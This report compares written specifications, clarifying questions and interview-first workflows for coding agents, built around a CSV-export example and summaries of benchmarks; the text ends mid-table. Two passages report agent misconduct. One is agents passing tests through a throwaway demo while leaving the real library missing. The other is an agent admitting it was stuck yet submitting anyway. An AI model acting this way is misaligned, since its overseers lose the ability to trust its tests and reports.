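# Written specifications versus clarifying questions for telling coding agents what to build

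## Why a request to a coding agent leaves decisions open

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task over many steps. A person gives it a request in ordinary prose, and it returns changed code. A request of a sentence or two rarely covers everything the code will have to do, so someone has to settle the remaining details. The person can provide them beforehand in a written specification, answer the agent's questions as they come up, or let the agent conduct an interview and draft the specification from the answers. Researchers have only begun to test which of these works best, and for which details, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

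### From request to code

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. The agent does this through a loop. The harness, which is the program around the model, passes the user's message to the model. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is an instruction to open a file, search the code or run a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the text the model reads, and runs the model again. Codex has the same kind of loop, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

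Recorded sessions follow roughly that order. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The agents typically read and searched first, then edited files and built the program.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, stopping when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. No step in the loop compares the request with what the user wants. The tests don't do this either, because the existing ones predate the feature and any new tests the agent writes will share the assumptions behind its code.

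### An export button with six open decisions

Suppose the owner of an online shop has a web page that lists customers' orders, and types: "add a CSV export to the orders page". (CSV, for comma-separated values, is a plain text format for tables that any spreadsheet program opens.) A programmer would understand the sentence at once. It still leaves at least these decisions open:

- Which orders go into the file? It could be every order the shop ever took, the ones that match the filter on the screen, or only the fifty on the current page of results.
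- Which columns? The screen may show four, while the database holds thirty, among them home addresses and the staff's private notes.
- What date format? 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York.
- Who may export? Perhaps everyone who can open the page, perhaps only managers, since one click now puts the customer list on somebody's laptop.
- What happens with two million rows? Code that builds the whole file in memory before sending it works in a demonstration and may bring down the server in a busy December.
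- Do deleted orders count? Much shop software keeps a deleted order in the database and merely marks it as deleted, so a simple query brings it back.

The finished program will reflect some choice on each of these points. Code that exports orders either includes deleted orders or omits them, so the agent makes that choice even if it never mentions it. It can look for the answer in the existing code, guess, or ask.

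A coding agent can often settle an open decision by reading the existing code, which takes little effort. The code behind the orders page may already filter out deleted orders, and another export may already use a particular date format. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave six models shortened bug reports. They found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, partly about things the code would have shown them. But existing code may not show what the client wants from a new feature. The orders page may hide deleted orders because the staff find them distracting, while the accountant who wants the export may need those orders included. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told the agents they tested that what the present code does is "evidence,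 not proof" of what the client wants from the new software.

An agent can guess right. In one of the runs that Vijayvargiya and colleagues print, Qwen 3 Coder was given a shortened report about two-digit years in dates. It drew on web standards and programming conventions from its training, decided that the code's cutoff year of 70 was the fault, and wrote a correct fix after little searching. But a right guess looks the same as a wrong one until somebody checks. The shop's owner will probably be annoyed by a wrong date format within a day, while a wrong guess about who may export could go unnoticed for a year.

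Coding agents seldom ask clarifying questions in ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, whereas users pushed back, with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, after roughly 46% of prompts. The gap doesn't measure how many questions the agent should have asked, because many turns need none (the most common specific request was to explain existing code) and much of the pushback must concern plain bugs. The developers in the sample are also early adopters, and a language model classified their pushback. Still, users do much of the correcting after the fact.

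Each additional open decision also lowers the chance that the agent gets everything right. If an agent had an 80% chance of settling each of the six as the owner would, and the chances were independent, it would get all six right about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). Li and colleagues tested a similar situation. Their agents built software for 100 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each with about five requirements, and in one condition two of the models could not ask the client anything. In that condition, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the requirements on average and completed 6 of the 100 jobs in full, while GLM-5.3 Flash met 36% and completed 5. The condition is harsher than the shop owner's request, because the missing details included how the tests would call the software and what output they would expect, which nobody could reliably guess. Some of the failures must also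 be ordinary coding mistakes.

An omission does not always matter. Baumann and colleagues describe one type of user, the "vague requester", who leaves out details and lets the agent decide them. A user who will accept any readable date, for example, doesn't need to name a format. A task is therefore underspecified only if its description omits something the agent needs to produce a result the user would accept. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, counting only missing information that would keep an expert from producing a successful solution. A hidden requirement is one that the user has and the tests check, but that the opening request leaves out.

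### Specifications, questions and interviews

A written specification, or spec, is a document, fixed before coding starts, that states what a piece of software must do and how to tell whether it does it. For the export, it might take half a page. It could say that the file contains the orders that match the current filter, without deleted ones; that dates take the form 2026-04-03; that only managers see the button; and that above 50,000 rows the server prepares the file in the background and emails a link. It would end with a few acceptance tests, which check whether the delivered software meets a stated requirement. One test might create three orders, delete one, run the export and check that the file has two rows.

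Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives a similar definition in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* after trying three tools built around specs, and complains that people already use "spec" for any detailed prompt. She also separates specs from the general files that describe a codebase, which are easy to confuse with specs because both are text files in the same project. The agent reads an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in every session, whatever the task. The shop's rule on dates and the command that runs the tests belong there. The list of columns for this one export belongs in a spec, which matters only to work that creates or changes the export.

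A clarifying question is one the agent asks the user to get a requirement that the request left out or left ambiguous, such as "Should the file include every order, or only those the filter shows?" These questions are appealing because they can raise points the user hadn't thought of, but only if the agent notices them.

In the interview-first workflow, the agent questions the user, writes the answers into a spec, and only then codes from it. Something close to this seems to be common among people who use specs. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, and nearly all had the agent draft the spec while they supplied the intent and reviewed the draft. What a user explains only in a chat session disappears with the session, so colleagues cannot review it and later agents cannot read it.

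In all three methods, most of the conversation happens before coding begins. A check-in is any exchange with the user after that point, whether a question, a request for approval or a correction.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the practice of specifying software before writing it back five decades to the waterfall model, in which each stage of a project finishes before the next begins. They list long-standing complaints that specs take a lot of work to write, are hard to match to the code, and go out of date when the code changes and nobody updates them, which this report calls spec decay. Böckeler remembers a more ambitious version from early in her career, model-driven development, in which programmers described software in a formal notation and custom-built generators turned the description into code. It never took off for business applications, which she attributes to its overhead and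 awkward level of abstraction.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the practice has come back because "the reader has changed". An agent can read plain prose, so a spec no longer has to be formal or tied to a generator, and the agent that will write the code can draft the spec in minutes. Tools for spec-driven development, in which the agent plans, codes and verifies from the spec, have spread quickly. A GitHub search in July 2026 found spec files in 73,030 public projects, 13,749 of them from a single app-generating account. Almost all the files dated from 2025 or later.

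Prose specs have drawbacks, though. Böckeler generated code several times from the same spec and got different results. She also points out that a formal notation let software help the writer produce a valid, complete and consistent spec. A prose spec that never mentions deleted orders can still read well, but it leaves the decision about them as open as the eight-word request did.

### How the experiments work

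To measure whether a question or a spec helped, researchers need to know everything the user wanted, which real users seldom write down. Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided against using naturally vague bug reports for this reason. In most experiments, researchers therefore start with complete requirements, withhold most of them from the agent, and measure how much it recovers.

For the shop, an experimenter would write down the answers to all six decisions but give the agent only the eight-word request. A second language model, the simulated user, would play the owner and answer the agent's questions from the full list. Once the agent had finished, the experimenter would run acceptance tests that the agent had never seen, and a program that exported deleted orders would fail.

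Vijayvargiya and colleagues built their experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote every report as a summary too vague to solve the problem from. Each model then worked under three conditions. In the Full condition it had the original report; in Hidden, it had only the summary and no one to ask; in Interaction, it had the summary and could question a simulated reporter, also GPT-4o, who had the original. The reporter answered questions in at most three exchanges, and replied "I don't have that information" when the report did not cover the question. Only the available information changes between Hidden and Interaction, which makes the comparison clean. However, naturally vague reports contain more error messages and code fragments than the summaries do, so the experiment probably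 makes missing information look somewhat more harmful than it usually is.

Li and colleagues used real Upwork jobs whose initial requests left out requirements. Each client had paid at least $4,000 for the job. GPT-6 Astra read the requests and the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers and extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery. Two human reviewers then checked these for consistency with the tests. In the paper's invented illustration, an agent might ask which cancellations qualify for a refund, much like the deleted-orders problem. The simulated client is not allowed to volunteer the specification, and if an agent asks for everything at once, the client asks which part to discuss first. Once the agent decides it has asked enough, it can't ask anything more and builds the software alone. A job counts as a success only if every acceptance test passes.

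Unlike a real client, this simulated client also had a supervising model that read each reply before the agent saw it and could send it back for revision. The supervising model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those went from incorrect to correct. So even with the complete requirements, the client first gave about 258 wrong answers, or about 6% of all replies.

Other designs change how the user takes part. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), the agent builds a website from a one-line request, and a simulated user with a hidden requirements document comments after each version. *SWE-Together* (2026) departs from the usual practice of giving the agent one fixed instruction. Its 109 tasks are rebuilt from real sessions with several turns.

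Unlike the shop's owner, nearly all of these users have already decided what they want. A simulated owner who is asked about two million rows has the answer on a list, but the real one may never have considered the question. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees discovered what they had left undecided only when they read the agent's draft. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that their simulated reporter may be more cooperative than real people, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users differ from real ones in how they interact and how the exchanges fail. An experiment of this kind therefore measures how well an agent extracts answers that already exist, and provides little evidence about users who still have to work them out.

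Tests can also mislead. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents for a software library, a package of code for other programs to use. Agents that could run the tests while working sometimes passed them by copying the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and left the library itself unused or missing. Li and colleagues prevent this by keeping their tests private. But a private test catches a wrong decision only if somebody thought to test for it. If every test logs in as a manager, for example, none will detect that any visitor can download an export.

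## How a written specification guides the agent

A coding agent's harness adds a written specification to the text the model reads, alongside the user's message and the project's code, and the model interprets it as it does the rest. The model can misread a spec written in ordinary prose, or write code that contradicts it. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?*, the documentation for one of the most widely used tools for spec-driven development, overstates what such a spec does when it describes specifications as executable, "directly generating working implementations rather than just guiding them". A test is a stronger check, because a program runs it and it fails when the code is wrong. How much a spec helps therefore depends on how clearly it is written and how much of it somebody turns into tests.

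### From intent to finished code

*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, divides the work into four phases. The team first specifies what the software should do, without deciding how to build it. It then plans which technologies to use, how to store the data, and how the parts connect. During implementation, the agent breaks the plan into small tasks and writes the code and tests for each. Finally, the team validates the result against the spec and, where the two differ, decides which one to correct. A person should review the output of each phase before the agent starts the next, because a wrong sentence in the requirements takes a minute to fix, but the mistake takes much longer to undo once code is built on it.

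Three popular tools turn these phases into Markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Kiro is Amazon's code editor, Spec Kit is GitHub's set of commands and templates for other agents, and OpenSpec comes from Fission AI.

| Step | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | requirements.md | spec.md | proposal.md and a change spec |
| How to build it | design.md | plan.md, with notes on research and data | design.md |
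| In what order | tasks.md | tasks.md | tasks.md |
| Once the code is finished | The team updates one set of requirements per feature | The team chooses what to keep | The tool merges the change spec into a lasting spec and archives the change |

Böckeler tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025, and both have probably changed since. Kiro wrote its requirements as user stories, one-sentence wishes of the form "As a manager, I want...", each with acceptance criteria in the pattern "given, when, then". Its design document included data models, error handling and a testing strategy. Each entry in the task list ended with the numbers of the requirements it served, so a reviewer could trace code back to the requirement it implemented. Böckeler could also run the tasks one by one and look at the changes after each.

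Spec Kit starts from a "constitution", which is an instruction file rather than a spec because its principles apply to every change. The user then types a command for each step, and the tool fills in templates. One modest feature produced eight files, some of which ended in checklists, for instance on whether the requirements were complete. The agent ticks the checklists itself, so a tick records only the model's own judgement.

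OpenSpec describes the current system separately from planned changes to it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it keeps one lasting spec for each "capability", meaning a part of the system such as order management. Each new change gets its own folder with a proposal, a design, a task list and a change spec, which lists the requirements to add or alter. The change spec for the shop's CSV export would be a few lines long, and OpenSpec would merge it into the lasting spec on orders when the work was complete. An agent adding a PDF export next year could then read how the CSV export behaves, provided spec decay hasn't affected the spec by then.

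The tools thus differ in how long a spec stays in use. Böckeler distinguishes teams that drop the spec after one task, teams that keep it and edit it as the feature changes, and teams that edit only the spec and leave the code entirely to a generator. Tessl, the third tool she tried, was exploring the last approach and marked its generated files with a warning not to edit them. Piskala points out that carmakers already work this way. Their engineers draw control logic as diagrams in Simulink, and a certified generator turns the diagrams into code that nobody edits by hand. Coding agents are less predictable, though, because a language model can produce different code from the same spec on each run.

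### A specification for the CSV export

For the shop's export, the document that states what to build might look like this:

```
CSV export of orders

Purpose
  Managers want to sort and total orders in a spreadsheet.

Requirements
  R1  The file contains every order that matches the current
      filter, across all pages of results, except deleted orders.
  R2  Columns: order number, date, customer name, total, status.
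  R3  Dates have the form 2026-04-03.
  R4  Only managers can obtain the file.
  R5  Above 50,000 rows, the server prepares the file in the
      background and emails the manager a link.

Acceptance criteria
  A1  (R1) Given three orders, one of them deleted,
      when a manager exports, then the file has two order rows.
  A2  (R1) Given 120 paid and 30 unpaid orders and the filter
      "paid", when a manager exports, then the file has 120 order rows.
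  A3  (R4) Given a logged-in user who is not a manager, when that
      user opens the download address directly, then the server
      refuses and sends no file.
  A4  (R5) Given 50,001 matching orders, when a manager exports,
      then the manager receives an email with a working link.

Out of scope
  Other file formats; scheduled exports.
```

The design document would explain how to build this, which might mean reusing the query behind the orders page, which already leaves out deleted orders, and sending rows as the agent's code reads them from the database so that it never holds a large file in memory. The task list would then contain entries such as "add the manager check to the download address (R4)". The agent takes the entries in order and runs its usual loop of reading, editing and testing on each.

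R4 shows how much wording can matter. A looser version of this spec might say "only managers see the button". An agent could follow that exactly, hiding the button from everyone else but leaving the download address open to any employee who types it in. A3 is meant to catch this failure. An essay from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes how a careful spec can fail this way: "it says what you wrote, not what you meant".

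### What the agent gains and what it still lacks

A spec gives the agent the same text in every session. If the owner says only in a chat that the export is for managers, an agent that tidies up the permissions code a month later may remove the manager check. If the project's spec includes that rule as R4, the agent can read it first. One tool maker whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed likewise said that with a spec the agent does not start "from zero every time". A spec can also include facts the agent cannot infer. One interviewee's design documents list the error codes of the services his software connects to, so that the agent handles them properly.

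The spec also gives the agent something to test against. Without one, an agent that forgets about deleted orders will most likely leave them out of its tests too. A1 translates almost word for word into a test, and the requirement behind it comes from the owner. This advantage shrinks when the agent writes the spec, code and tests, and nobody reads the spec closely. Agarwal and colleagues warn that one misunderstanding can then spread to all three, and their interviews suggest that this way of working is common. Nearly all participants verified code mainly through tests that agents had written, and most of those who used spec tools but had not built one read specs only in part or had other agents review them. Most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves did not complain about verification. This is only an association, but it suggests that a reader with ten minutes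 should spend them on the acceptance criteria.

A written specification doesn't alert the owner when the agent misreads it. Suppose the orders page has both a status menu and a search box, and the agent takes "the current filter" in R1 to mean only the menu. A manager who searches for one customer and clicks the button will get every customer's orders. A2 still passes because it tests only the menu. If the owner had explained the feature to a colleague, the colleague might have asked "including the search box?", or the owner might have noticed the misunderstanding from the colleague's reply. With only the document, the owner learns of the mistake from the finished export or from a customer.

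A document also can't include a choice that nobody thought of. If the shop sells in pounds and euros, the "total" column in R2 will mix the two, and a manager who adds it up will get a meaningless figure, even though the software meets all four acceptance criteria. Agents fill such gaps using whatever information they have. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) quotes a practitioner whose team specified only the database. The agents built the rest of the data model as "a direct copy of the database", the only reference they had.

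An agent may ignore even a clear and correct line. When Böckeler used Spec Kit to extend existing code, its research step correctly described the existing classes, but the agent took those descriptions as a specification of new classes and generated them all again. At other times it followed a rule from the constitution too eagerly and went far beyond what she wanted. She concluded that a model with a larger context window, which lets it read more text at once, won't necessarily take proper account of everything in it.

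The O'Reilly essay recommends reviewing the spec before implementation starts, because an agent that faithfully carries out a flawed spec produces coherent code that may pass every check. It suggests having a different agent check the draft for contradictions, untestable claims and ways to satisfy the written criteria while violating the intent. That reviewer might well notice that "filter" is ambiguous. It would notice the two currencies only if it looked in the database, and it could not know which one the managers want.

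### What practitioners put in their specs

Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, combined their 21 interviews with evidence from Reddit and public repositories. They held the interviews between May and September 2026, and eight of the participants had released their own spec tool. They also coded 154 Reddit posts and comments by theme, 99 of which concerned spec-driven development. The 266 repositories they analysed each had at least ten stars, a recognised open-source licence and ten or more recorded changes to the project's specs. To judge what the specs contained, they gave 1,000 of the files to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and required it to quote a passage in support of every label. OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files in the sample, so the results mostly describe users of those two tools.

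The documentation of both tools says to keep implementation detail out of the spec, but by the study's estimate, 77.6% of specs contain some, and in 58.2% it fills a section or more. Of the specs with such detail, 75% name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. The interviewees gave sensible reasons for including it. One team spells out the method wherever it believes the agent has "very low capability", and others add conventions and internal interfaces that the agent can't guess. These details also speed up spec decay, which no participant mentioned. If the export's spec names the function that formats dates and somebody renames the function, that line becomes wrong even though the export still behaves as the owner wanted.

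An estimated 82.0% of the specs describe new features. This fits the interviews, in which most people said they reserved specs for large or complex work and fixed bugs by prompting the agent directly. One explained that an urgent fix to a live system leaves "no time" for the whole procedure. A few decided by how serious a failure would be, not by the size of the work, which seems the better rule for the export because its code is small but releases the customer list.

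### What a specification costs

The clearest figures on time and token use come from one team's Reddit post, quoted by Agarwal and colleagues. The team found that spec-driven runs typically took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers bill. After months of use, the team said it "couldn't prove" the specs had improved the code. The post doesn't include the underlying data, and other teams' results may differ.

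The interview findings are similar on cost and more favourable on quality. Most participants found that specs made the agent's work more reliable, with less debugging and rework, though they couldn't separate this benefit from the improvement in models over the same months. Their accounts suggest that specs move effort from coding to planning. One complained that 80% of his tokens went into the plan, and another said that specs saved him rework but not money. One participant preferred direct prompting to detailed plans, and users in several Reddit posts reported no clear gain over direct prompting. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about specs, so sceptics are probably less common among them than among programmers in general.

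Reading specs takes time too. When Böckeler gave Kiro a small bug to fix, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files to review that she thought she could have built the feature with ordinary prompting in the same time, and she never finished the full implementation. She writes that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". A participant in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* expected that nobody would want to read everything the agents had produced. But one tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that he now reads a concise spec instead of reviewing code, which he found more tiring. Length probably explains the difference. A reviewer can check the export's spec above in a few minutes, but might only skim a version four times as long.

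### Whether better specifications produce better code

Piskala writes that "controlled studies" show error reductions of up to 50% when humans refine the specs, but neither of the two articles cited supports this. InfoQ's *Spec Driven Development* describes an architecture in which tools generate and check code from machine-readable specs. It draws on its authors' experience and contains neither a controlled study nor the 50% figure. Red Hat's *How spec-driven development improves AI coding quality* (2025) is a tutorial. It sets a goal of "95% or higher accuracy" in implementing a spec at the first attempt, but reports no measurements.

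The academic evidence is also thin. Agarwal and colleagues found a course with 14 students, a study of four projects, and two frameworks that their creators had evaluated on their own systems. A larger study covered 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes), but it treated things such as linked issues or structured descriptions as specification, so it doesn't test the spec files that these tools produce.

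*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* scored the quality of specs in real repositories and compared the scores with measures of the code. Repositories with better specs tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.183 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation with code complexity was similar, at −0.206. Both are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. Squaring the correlation with bugs gives about 0.03, so differences in spec quality would account for some 3% of the variation in how repositories rank on bugs. The result also doesn't show that better specs caused the difference, since careful teams probably write both better specs and better code.

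*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) reports an experiment with an agent that writes a requirements document for itself before it starts coding. The agent begins with the task description, follows the project's dependencies to collect relevant code, and sorts what it finds into nine fixed attributes, from architecture to implementation details. To check the document, it generates code and tests from it and runs the tests. If any test fails, it treats the requirements as deficient, classifies the fault as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and revises them. It keeps the best version from each round and records the revisions that didn't help.

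Tian compared WiseSpec with three other agents on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and two related sets, using two models. The reported average gain of 13.17% is the mean difference in percentage points over all 18 comparisons, and it depends heavily on two weak competitors. Against Claude Code, the strongest of the three, the average gain was about five points, with WiseSpec solving 36% of problems and Claude Code 30.8%. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the hardest benchmark, WiseSpec solved 56% and Claude Code 53%.

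Part of the five points may have little to do with requirements. Tian also reports how often each agent's changes could be applied to the project, whatever their quality. WiseSpec's could be applied for 93 to 100% of problems, and Claude Code's for 72 to 89%. Across the six settings combined, 38.6% of Claude Code's applicable changes were correct, against 36.6% of WiseSpec's. WiseSpec's extra applicable changes may well be for harder problems, so this comparison doesn't show that the requirements were useless. But WiseSpec also differs from its competitors in how it searches the code, the tests it writes for itself and its repeated attempts, and Tian's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the document from the effects of these differences.

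The experiment also involves no user. WiseSpec takes its requirements from the issue and the existing code, so it can recover a convention that the project already follows, but not a preference that the owner never wrote down. Its tests come from the same requirements as its code, so a misreading can go unnoticed. The benchmarks consist of reported issues in existing projects, often the kind of work for which practitioners skip the spec. The results are some evidence that organising the available information before coding helps a little, and that the benefit may shrink as models improve. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of a document in which the shop's owner writes down what the export should do.

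### How much detail to write

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe five stages of increasing rigour: a wish in plain language, clarification, a structured specification, constraints that a program can check, and a formal specification. For the export, the owner's eight words are the wish, and the spec above, with its numbered requirements and criteria, is a structured specification. The next step would be to turn A1 to A4 into tests that run on every change. Piskala describes tools, such as Cucumber, that can run given-when-then sentences directly as tests once a programmer has connected each sentence to the code.

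An executable contract goes further, because tools generate parts of the software from its machine-readable definition. InfoQ gives the example of a service that accepts orders, where a definition of a few lines requires the quantity to be a whole number above zero. From this definition, tools generate the data types, the code that checks incoming requests, and the tests that compare the running service with the definition. An order for −1 items then gets an error message, though nobody wrote that check by hand. The shop could treat R3 and R4 this way, since a date format and a permission are easy to state precisely. The choice of columns would benefit less, because a program can check that the five columns are present but cannot find out that the managers needed a sixth.

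The O'Reilly essay argues that total effort is lowest with a specification somewhere between a one-line prompt and a full set of executable criteria. A one-line prompt takes almost no effort to write, but the user then has to repeatedly read the result, explain what was wrong and check again. A full set of executable criteria takes real effort to write, but can then repeat the same check with no further work. For a small task with clear limits, the essay recommends a goal, a few examples, a list of things not to do and some acceptance criteria. It recommends more detail for routine data handling, which is easy to test, and for chains of agents, where one agent's misreading becomes the next one's starting point. It recommends less for exploratory work, because a detailed spec would rule out options that the work is supposed to find.

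Models also become less reliable as their input grows, even on simple tasks, according to work by the company Chroma that the essay cites. The essay adds that when a project is full of old plans, the model averages across competing descriptions of the same software. It recommends deleting prose that only repeats what the code expresses.

Piskala reaches a similar rule, to use the least rigour that removes the ambiguity, but applies it differently. He says simple programs for creating, reading and changing records need only a minimal spec, while O'Reilly's essay lists the same kind of work among the cases where more specification is soon worth the effort. Which advice applies depends on whether the requirements really are obvious, because Piskala's exemption covers only those that people are unlikely to misinterpret. The export sounds like such a case, but it left six decisions open. People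 who judge how much detail to write by how simple a task sounds will therefore tend to write too little.

Nobody has yet measured how much specification minimises cost. Wang and Liu call this amount the "minimum sufficient specification", but they present it as a hypothesis and say that their cost curves are illustrative and the true shape is unknown. Agarwal and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount of implementation detail while keeping the task and the model fixed. In the meantime, developers can use Wang and Liu's criteria for choosing the level of rigour: ambiguity, impact, irreversibility and how easily someone can verify the result.

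By these criteria, the permission in the export spec deserves an executable test, because the owner can't take back a customer list once the wrong person has downloaded it. The date format needs only one line, because the agent can correct a mistake there in minutes.

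## How an agent notices a gap and asks about it

In the export's spec, "the current filter" could mean the status menu alone or the menu and the search box together. To resolve this, a coding agent has to notice the ambiguity, decide that it justifies interrupting the owner, ask a question the owner can answer, and build what the answer describes. It can fail at any of these steps. It may see only one reading, or see both but decide the status menu is more likely and not ask. It may ask "Should the export respect the current filter?", hear "yes", and learn nothing. Or it may be told to include the search box and then, forty steps later, reuse an existing function that reads only the menu.

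Researchers can usually observe only whether an agent asks a question. An agent that overlooks a gap and an agent that notices it but guesses both write code without asking, so most experiments don't separate noticing a gap from deciding whether to ask about it.

### Noticing that something is missing

In the Interaction condition of their bug-fixing experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents that details were missing and that they should ask for them. Without such an instruction, the models almost never asked, however vague the summary. Another experiment tested whether agents can notice missing details without being told. Each agent randomly received either the original bug report or the vague summary, and could question the simulated reporter. The instructions had three versions. The neutral one told the agent to ask about anything unclear. The moderate one told it to check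 for missing details before attempting a solution. The strong one told it that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

An ideal agent would ask questions about every summary and none about the original reports, which are complete. In the table, a missed gap is a summary the model asked nothing about, and a needless question is one about an original report.

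| Model | Gaps missed, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Gaps missed, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts under the strong wording, judging 89% of the reports correctly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate wording, at 84%. Llama asked about nearly every report under the stronger wordings, Qwen 3 Coder asked about none under any wording, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more the instructions encouraged questions. Users can therefore get some models to ask more questions by requesting them, but most of these models did not reliably ask the extra questions about the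 reports that needed them.

The test is easy in that an agent could do well by looking at length alone, since the summaries are short and vague while the originals are full of error messages and code. But it counts only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that reads the code for longer before asking would be scored as having missed the gap.

Many gaps become visible only after work has begun. The request for a CSV export doesn't mention that the shop sells in two currencies, so the agent has to find that out from the database. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks around such gaps. It uses 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of issues from large real projects, and 150 tasks in which the agent turns a plain-language question into a database query. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary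 facts in each task, 1,131 in all. Some gaps are missing values, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Others are ambiguous phrases, and about a fifth are contradictions, such as a request for northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

In a test of whether the agent had to explore to find the gaps, Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions about the database tasks but could not look at the database. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look. The rate fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions before reading anything will probably miss most gaps like the two currencies.

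Some researchers use a separate part of the system to notice gaps. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), an early design, used one model to judge whether a request was clear and a second, trained for the purpose, to write a question if it was not. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, applied the idea to coding agents and tested it on another version of SWE-bench Verified with details withheld. One agent looks for missing information and another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, the system solved 69.40% of the tasks, against 61.20% for a standard single agent. According to the abstract, this closes the gap to agents that had complete instructions. The system also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

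Edwards and Schuster argue that current agents are "largely optimized for autonomous execution", which would explain why an agent with no code to finish notices more gaps. But a second agent probably also uses more computation per task, so the eight-point difference may partly come from extra reasoning about the problem.

*CONTRA* (2026), a newer test, is less encouraging. It compared several ways of asking, each limited to five questions per task, in coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions, and so did a plain instruction that let the model decide whether to ask. CONTRA's own method collects many candidate questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. For the export, it would keep "Do deleted orders count?" and drop a question about what to call a variable.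 This method scored best with all four models, and it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same model. The results come from the method's own developer and cover short programming problems, but they suggest that newer models still overlook gaps unless something makes them search.

### Deciding to ask or to assume

Trinh and colleagues could partly separate noticing a gap from deciding to ask about it, because they examined what the agents wrote while working. A language model classified more than 3,600 failed runs. In 45% of the runs in one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the agent explicitly admitted it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models mostly reasoned from wrong beliefs without suspecting a gap, so giving them a way to ask changed little.

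An agent that asked about everything would miss no gaps, but it would take longer than doing the job by hand. The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, therefore penalizes both missed gaps and unnecessary questions. Recall (R) is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that address a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two. If an agent asks the shop's owner three questions, each about a different one of the six open decisions, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. If it asks thirty questions, six of which cover the six decisions, its recall is 100%, its precision is 20% and its Ask-F1 is 33%.

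In the experiment, the agent sends each question through a tool. A language model compares the question with the list of gaps and returns either the missing fact or the words "irrelevant question". The table shows how often each model solved a task when it had all the facts and when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
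|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
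| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
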